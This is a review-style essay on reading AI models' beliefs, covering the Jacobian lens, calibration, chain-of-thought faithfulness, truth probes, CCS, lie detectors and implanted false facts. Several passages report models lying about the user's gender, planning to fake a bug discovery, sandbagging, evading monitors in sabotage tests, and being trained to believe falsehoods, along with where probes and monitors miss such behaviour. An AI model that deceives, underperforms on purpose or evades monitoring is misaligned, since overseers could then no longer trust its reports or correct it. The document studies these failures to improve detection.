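Each lens vector corresponds to one token, so the lens can only identify concepts that have a one-token name. For example, "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. When the researchers replaced a country, month, animal or number with another of its kind across 16 types of question, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials. The one-token restriction may explain some of the failures. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model does small sums outside the J-space or represents small numbers along directions that don't match the words for them.

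A model's vocabulary can also make more concepts visible in a readout. The review describes preliminary work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases as single tokens. Four of these, with meanings such as "what does it mean", appeared in the readouts of ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary would have no single token for such a concept, even if the model represented it. Given a remark that a boiled egg every morning is "hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the four phrases, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. But merely removing the phrases had little effect, and the researchers picked the published examples by hand, so it is not yet clear what the phrases do.

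Averaging causes a different kind of error. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) measured how strongly each position influences later ones and found the influence concentrated in a minority of pairs. Averaging over all positions adds noise from the other pairs to the matrix, and using only the strongest 10 to 20 per cent of positions made the lens significantly better. Readouts from roughly the first third of Claude's layers are mostly unintelligible, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot say whether those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read it. The developers of a variant called the *R-lens* report far fewer incoherent words in early layers, and some concepts that the Jacobian lens never showed, so at least some of the unintelligibility seems to come from the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that in the final layers the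 readouts converge on the model's output and add no information to it.

Even in the middle layers, the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activity. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mostly represent syntax and other low-level matters, but some of the activity there contains information that people would want to read. For example, Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text with lines of about equal width and break its own lines in the right place, which requires tracking their length. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. Replacing the forties with the sixties in its activity changed that answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

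An empty readout is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks some information or isn't using it. Gurnee and colleagues draw the same conclusion for safety monitoring, because a harmful behavior that training has made automatic might never appear in the lens.

*Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) objects that there is no unique way to split activity into lens vectors, and that the result depends on how many vectors one allows. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this. The objection affects their estimates of how much activity lies inside the J-space more than it affects the ranked lists of words, which don't require the split.

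### Does it work in other models?

The reviewer received a draft before publication and repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 prompts to fit the lens.

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Questions in other languages | Replicated |
| Recognising misspelt words | Replicated |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
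| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Did not replicate |

The reviewer concludes that the core claims hold, which seems generous given that the review had singled out rhymes, arithmetic and two-step questions as some of the most convincing evidence from Claude. The reviewer suggests that the two-step questions, which used pairs such as France and Paris, were too easy, and that experimental error or a weaker model could explain the other failures. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence for successive unspoken steps is still stronger in Claude than in Qwen. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, a public web tool, does show "spiders" at the top of a Qwen model's readout for the question about legs, but this is a single example.

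*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested lens vectors in 19 models from five families, with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. In 18 of the models, adding a word's vector about halfway through the network ranked that word first among 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of words. In Qwen3-8B, the figure was 52 per cent at that depth but 98.7 per cent deeper in the network. So the vectors do what their derivation predicts in a wide range of models. However, the experiment tested only whether they can push a model towards a word, which is easier than finding a word it represents but does not say.

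*Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for an unspoken intermediate step in the internal activity of models that had answered a question and then seen other models' answers. In two Qwen models, the Jacobian lens detected this step many layers before the logit lens did. In Gemma, both detected it only near the output. Llama fell in between, with an average readout of 0.52 for the Jacobian lens and 0.07 for the logit lens when the other models agreed with its answer. The researchers chose the layers for Llama and one of the Qwen models because the Jacobian lens did well at those layers on separate development data, so these figures show the lens under favorable conditions.

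The Jacobian lens did badly in an informal test on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The logit lens recovered the next word better in all 11 layers tested in the smallest version and in 22 of 23 in the next size up. The test used 60 prompts, and the Jacobian lens was fitted on 30 sequences, later 150. The small samples are probably not the main issue, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for it to beat the other lenses at finding intermediate concepts in Sonnet 4.5. More importantly, the Jacobian lens also came last at predicting the next word in Claude. Its worse performance on the following five words in GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, but nobody checked whether it could find an unspoken step.

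Newer versions may make some of these comparisons obsolete. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a J++-lens by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which keeps one matrix per layer but filters the Jacobians before averaging them. The R-lens's developers report that its advantage over the original lens grows with model size, and that its directions for intermediate concepts have larger causal effects.

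### One word, several readings

Even with these improvements, the answer is still a list of words without grammar. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might come from working out how many legs a spider has, or from doubting that it has eight. The word "fake" appeared in several of Anthropic's safety tests, and the researchers interpreted it in different ways. In the blackmail scenario, they took it to mean that the model had recognised a test. In another, Opus 4.5 received invented search results, and they took it to mean that the model distrusted the results. In a third, Opus 4.6 had failed to find a software bug and was about to insert one and report it as a discovery, and they took "fake" to describe the model's own plan.

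Each interpretation fits its context, but it also came from that context. The review therefore recommends using the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour, and warns that using it to confirm them would probably produce many false positives.

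## When does an output or readout show what a model believes?

An output or readout is good evidence of a belief when it is usually right about familiar matters, stays consistent when the question changes form, and reflects something that shapes the model's other behaviour. Writers on neural networks use the word "belief" for at least four things, and not all of them meet these conditions:

- A class probability is the number that softmax gives to one label.
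- A statement is text that a language model writes, including any reasoning before its answer.
- A decodable state is internal activity from which another program can work out a fact.
- A guiding state is internal activity that changes the model's behaviour in a way that fits its content.

What a model says it believes can conflict with how it behaves. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained a language model to treat its user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, the model used the feminine forms. It replied that it had no information when asked directly whether the user was male or female, so anyone who took that reply as its belief would have mispredicted the translation.

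### What a class probability measures

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right:

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs with three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Photographs | Correct labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 540 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |
| 0.55 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |

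This classifier is overconfident by 0.05 at every level. Similarly, the average confidence of Hein and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network was about 0.04 above its accuracy.

Engineers can often reduce a classifier's overconfidence by dividing all its logits by the same number. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives the higher-scoring class a probability of 0.88, and halving the logits lowers it to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, so every photograph keeps its label. Calibration can therefore improve even though the network has learned nothing new about pictures. A program can also be perfectly calibrated with almost no knowledge. If half the photographs in a collection show cats, a program that answers "cat, 0.5" every time is perfectly calibrated.

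A model that is calibrated on one collection of inputs may not be calibrated on another. The CIFAR-10 network remained confident about photographs of house numbers, which belonged to none of its ten categories. Its softmax output could not indicate this, because the ten probabilities must sum to one. Even ten equal probabilities would not mean "none of these", since the network could return the same numbers for a blurred photograph that might show any of the ten.

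A softmax classifier's probability for a class assumes that the picture shows one of the listed classes. If a picture has a 1 per cent chance of showing one of ten listed classes, and a 90 per cent chance of showing a cat if it does, the correct softmax probability for "cat" is 0.90, but the chance that the picture shows a cat is 0.009. Adding a "none of these" category helps only with inputs like the examples used to train that category.

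A language model's probabilities are for the next token, so they may not show what the model believes about the world. After "In the story, the moon is made of", a high probability for "cheese" is a good prediction about the text, whatever the model believes about the real moon.

### Does stated reasoning mention what drove the answer?

Many language models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A common way to test whether this text is faithful is to plant a cause and see whether the text mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the procedure:

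1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to one of the options.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model ends up with the hinted answer after first giving another.
4. Have a second language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The last step follows Chen and colleagues (2025), among others. A simple keyword search can mislead, since a text can mention a hint that had no influence.

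When a model switches to the hinted answer and never mentions the hint, its reasoning has probably left out a cause. This is a good reason not to treat such reasoning as a complete list of causes, but it is weaker evidence that the causes it does list are false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might bring a relevant fact into the reasoning, and that fact might then determine the answer. The experiments used models with only three to eight billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

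Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. If a serious mistake in the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step. The paper also reports that Feng and colleagues found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they tested only hints that invited the model to agree with the user, on one set of questions. Meek and colleagues separated faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader can follow the key factors in a model's behaviour from its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits some of those factors.

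OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable models of 2026, reports that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In adversarial tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

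These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions, and saw no sign of hidden messages in its reasoning. Better behaviour cannot explain the evasion in tests that called for misbehaviour, though it might otherwise leave a model with less to reveal. When a model can evade monitoring, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

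### Four criteria for a belief

If a model's statements can leave things out, one might look for beliefs in its internal activity. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) proposed four criteria for deciding whether an internal state counts as a belief. They imagine a probe, a separate program that labels a sentence "true" or "false" by reading the model's activity while the model processes it.

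| Criterion | Requirement | An example that passes | An example that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know | Most true sentences about capital cities come out as true | True and false sentences about capitals come out alike |
| Coherence | Results fit together across negation, rewording and logical combinations | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same result | "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both come out as true |
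| Uniformity | The same decoding works across subjects | A direction found with sentences about cities also separates true from false sentences about plants | That direction does not separate the sentences about plants |
| Use | The model relies on the state as it would on a belief | Pushing "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes the model recommend a newspaper in the rain | The same push changes none of the model's answers |

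A state can meet each criterion to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because beliefs are supposed to help explain why a model succeeds. They acknowledge that misleading training data could give a model reasonable but false beliefs, but they consider truth much easier to test than reasonableness. Accuracy can be tested only on settled questions, while coherence can also be tested on unsettled ones. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a state that marks both "even" and "odd" as true is incoherent.

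*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) gives the example that shows most clearly why the fourth criterion is needed. A forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about share prices, so the forecaster predicts the opposite of whatever the uncle says. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but the uncle does not believe them, and he buys shares according to his own predictions. Likewise, a probe can extract accurate answers from a model that does not use them.

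Use is also the hardest criterion to test, because nobody can fully explain how a large model produces its output. A model trying to inform its user and a model trying to deceive its user would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write opposite things.

### Why truth probes disappointed

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt a kind of probe that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences labelled true or false. They built theirs for LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta, and tested it on subjects left out of the probe's training, then on sentences with the word "not" added. The ranges below cover three of the model's layers, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

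| Test sentences | Negated sentences in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | None | 81–83% |
| Negated scientific facts | None | 37–41% |
| Negated scientific facts | About companies | 53–60% |
| Statements about companies | None | 72–77% |
| Negated statements about companies | None | 43–56% |
| Negated statements about companies | About scientific facts | 57–63% |

The probes classified 82 per cent of the original facts correctly, so a probe that ignored "not" would classify roughly 18 per cent of the negated facts correctly. The actual scores lie between 18 per cent and chance, so the probes responded to the negation but did not interpret it correctly. In the third and sixth rows, the training data even included the original sentences and their labels.

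More negated sentences would probably improve the score, but Levinstein and Herrmann see a deeper problem. Training needs sentences with undisputed labels, and on those sentences truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "accepted by the scientific community". A probe could learn any of these and pass every available test, then fail on the disputed questions people want it for.

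*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, and sets out to test this with models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B. If that is right, the table describes LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model, better than it describes language models in general. Probes could still be detecting properties that coincide with truth rather than truth itself.

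Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid labels altogether. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), they set out to answer yes-or-no questions from a model's internal activity, without relying on its written answers or on human labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), pairs each question with "yes" and "no" and trains a probe p to minimise

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

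The first term of the loss penalises pairs of probabilities that do not sum to one, and the second penalises probabilities near 0.5. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme values however uncertain the language model is, so the probe's output cannot serve as a degree of belief.

CCS often exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in the original experiments and did slightly better than the models' own answers. Levinstein and Herrmann obtained only 50 to 57 per cent when they used pairs of plain sentences and their negations. In two of the three layers, the probe satisfied the formula almost perfectly by giving nearly 1 to sentences without "not" and nearly 0 to sentences with it, whether or not they were true.

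Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can satisfy the training objective by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 otherwise. A probe that returns h for the "yes" version and 1 − h for the "no" version has a loss of zero. The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers ran experiments to see which probes training finds.

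In one experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews with "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two simpler methods that also use no labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. The two simpler methods mostly sorted the prompts by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did too, some with 100 per cent accuracy, although the probes differed only in their random starting values.

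A second experiment added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random, and the methods recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt had described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so it was reasonable for the language model to use her opinion to predict how the text would continue. But the methods were supposed to separate what the model knows from what a character in the text thinks, and they still failed to do so.

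Plots of Chinchilla's activity still showed the difference between positive and negative reviews, though less prominently than they showed the added words or Alice's view. So the information was there, but the method found something else. As in an unconstrained image search, the result depended on what the objective rewarded and what was easiest to find.

### Testing lie detectors on models that lie

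Newer probes have detected lies well in models that researchers instruct to lie, but much less well in models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested four detectors, and all four tended to do better on more capable models when the lies were instructed and about trivia. That test covered 31 models with between two billion and a trillion parameters.

They then trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender or a tendency to underperform on mathematics questions in English. The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not use the model's reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. AUROC is the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

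| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe, which reads activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe, which reads activity as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

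The Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but its cut-off, which was set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary responses, was in the wrong place. A similar error had inflated an earlier result. The probe's developers had reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, but the figure fell to 73.2 per cent when Cooney and colleagues corrected the released code.

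The fourth detector, a language model that reads the chain of thought, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this detector because the researchers kept only training examples in which the hidden belief was visible in the reasoning.

The researchers had a good reason for this choice. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might be lying, might have come to believe it, or might have learned to repeat the claim without any belief about it. Only the first is a lie, so a test of lie detectors needs models known to believe the opposite of what they write. The researchers point out that establishing what a model believes is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that someone can already detect in some way.

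Testing behaviour on unfamiliar tasks partly solves this problem by providing evidence of what Herrmann and Levinstein call use. The translation question at the start of this section came from such a test. In the gender experiment, the two base models acted on the intended assumption in 60 and 78 per cent of cases. The models trained to underperform on mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94 per cent of new problems, some of which were disguised in words.

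Asking a model whether its own statements are true is a strong alternative to using probes. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, models classified their own statements as truthful or not with an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.88 for the best technique tested, even though some of the models had been trained to lie. However, that training had not taught them to defend their lies when asked to act as lie detectors, and a more thoroughly deceptive model might do so.

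Part of the difficulty may come from giving a probe only two possible answers. A model may have no view on a sentence, and a probe that must choose between "true" and "false" can't show this, just as a classifier with no "none of these" option can't show that an input fits none of its classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) argue in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and they propose a probe with more than two classes.

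### How deeply does a model hold an implanted fact?

Researchers can give a model a new belief and see how far it spreads, instead of trying to work out what the model already believes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared stating the fact in the prompt, editing selected weights, and training the model on 40,000 invented articles, textbooks and other documents written as if the fact were true. They then tested three aspects of how deeply the model believed the facts.

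The first was generality, which the researchers tested by asking the model for things that the false fact should affect indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's equipment costs. The model used the false fact in most of these answers after prompting or document training, but usually not after weight editing.

To test the second, robustness, the researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another language model argue against the fact for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference in a second model, Qwen3-32B. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training models on documents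 paired with the facts those documents assumed, so that a fact given later in a prompt would influence them more. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from ordinary prompting, but the models still gave them up when challenged repeatedly.

Robustness is an ambiguous sign of deep belief, because a person who keeps a belief through four rounds of good counter-arguments may hold it deeply or may be bad at weighing arguments. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current reasoning training gives models little incentive to criticise what they firmly believe.

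In the third test, a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge classified most implanted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted facts, which the models then dropped under pressure, so the probe alone did not distinguish a temporary assumption from settled knowledge.

A stricter probe could use any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths, including true facts implanted in the same way. It detected most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted through document training, it missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about slightly earlier events. These were the most plausible falsehoods. A detectable difference does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves a statement. The invented documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and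 the probe seems to have responded partly to how normal a statement sounded. The probe also used only linear differences in one layer of a smaller model, so missing a falsehood does not prove that the model treats it like a truth.

The hardest case was the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). After document training, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, yet it identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Which law the model relies on depends on the task, so by the coherence criterion it does not fully believe either one.

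### Pictures, gradients and readouts as evidence of belief

An optimised picture cannot be a belief, because it is an input rather than a state of the network, and it is neither true nor false. The picture for a curve detector supports the claim that the neuron responds to curves, which can be true, but that claim is the researcher's belief. The neuron's activity in response to a photograph is a better candidate. It indicates fairly accurately whether there is a curve at a given place, works across colours and textures, and can affect later layers. However, it does poorly on coherence, because one neuron cannot represent "either a curve or a corner, but not both".

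An input gradient can show which information a model's response depends on near one input, so it is evidence about what the model uses. But if we read logit gradients as beliefs, we would assign different beliefs to the three car classifiers that gave identical probabilities. The gradient of a log-probability avoids this problem, though it still isn't a claim about what the picture shows.

Of the three, the Jacobian lens comes closest to showing what a model believes. The swap of "spider" for "ant" is evidence that the model uses what the lens reads, and each layer's matrix is the same for every subject, which helps with uniformity. Accuracy is harder to assess because a single word usually makes no claim, though some readouts nearly do. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five in an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens showed "halfway"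 and "done", neither of which appeared in the prompt or the answer. One could test the accuracy of such readouts by counting how often "halfway" appears at the right moment in tasks of different lengths. The main gap is coherence, because a ranked list containing "fake" does not distinguish "this is fake" from "this is not fake". The lens therefore cannot yet be given the test that the truth probes failed.

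### Is "belief" the right word?

On one view, a system has a belief if attributing the belief to it successfully predicts its behaviour. Slocum and colleagues cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* among their influences. The best argument for this view is that people have always attributed beliefs to one another this way, with almost no access to anyone's brain. The approach is also useful for language models. Attributing to a model the belief that cakes bake at 450°F predicts the code it will write for an oven, its advice on kitchen safety and its estimate of costs, none of which anyone would think to list separately.

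A language model's behaviour gives us less evidence of its beliefs than a person's does. We can find out what a person believes by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under one such rule, a forecast of x earns 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it does not. Someone who thinks the chance is 0.7 expects 79 cents from answering 0.7 and only 70 cents from answering 1, so they have a reason to answer honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Its answers also depend on everything in the prompt, so a model playing a part can look much like one expressing its own view.

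Some researchers look for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. The strongest case for this approach is a model that claims the sky is green. The model might be lying, might believe the claim, or might produce it by reflex, and its behavior in untested situations would differ accordingly. Knowing which state produced the claim would help predict that behavior. Researchers can also inspect and change a model's activity in ways they can't with a person.

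A model might keep track of truth in many separate ways, with no single marker for a probe to find. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, and they call uniformity, the requirement that a model represent truth in the same way throughout, a pragmatic one. This weakens the claim that belief needs one identifiable state. Internal evidence is still valuable, because even an incomplete account of the mechanism can show that two models reached the same answers in different ways.

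A third view is that the word "belief" is misleading when applied to language models. Murray Shanahan has argued that a basic language model only predicts which words follow others, and that saying it has knowledge is like saying Wikipedia "knew" where Burundi was. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters because it helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text. Language models could therefore have beliefs, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

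The sceptical argument is stronger for image classifiers. A classifier only returns scores for a fixed list of labels. It cannot deny a label, combine it with another fact or act on it, so saying "it believes this is a starfish" predicts nothing beyond the high probability for that label. The phrase is also misleading for fooling images, because it implies that the network would treat the pattern as a starfish in other ways, and the network does nothing except score labels. If engineers connect the classifier to a car that brakes for pedestrians, its output does help guide behaviour, along with speed, distance and the state of the road. Any belief that there is a pedestrian ahead then belongs to the whole system, and the classifier's probability is one input to it.
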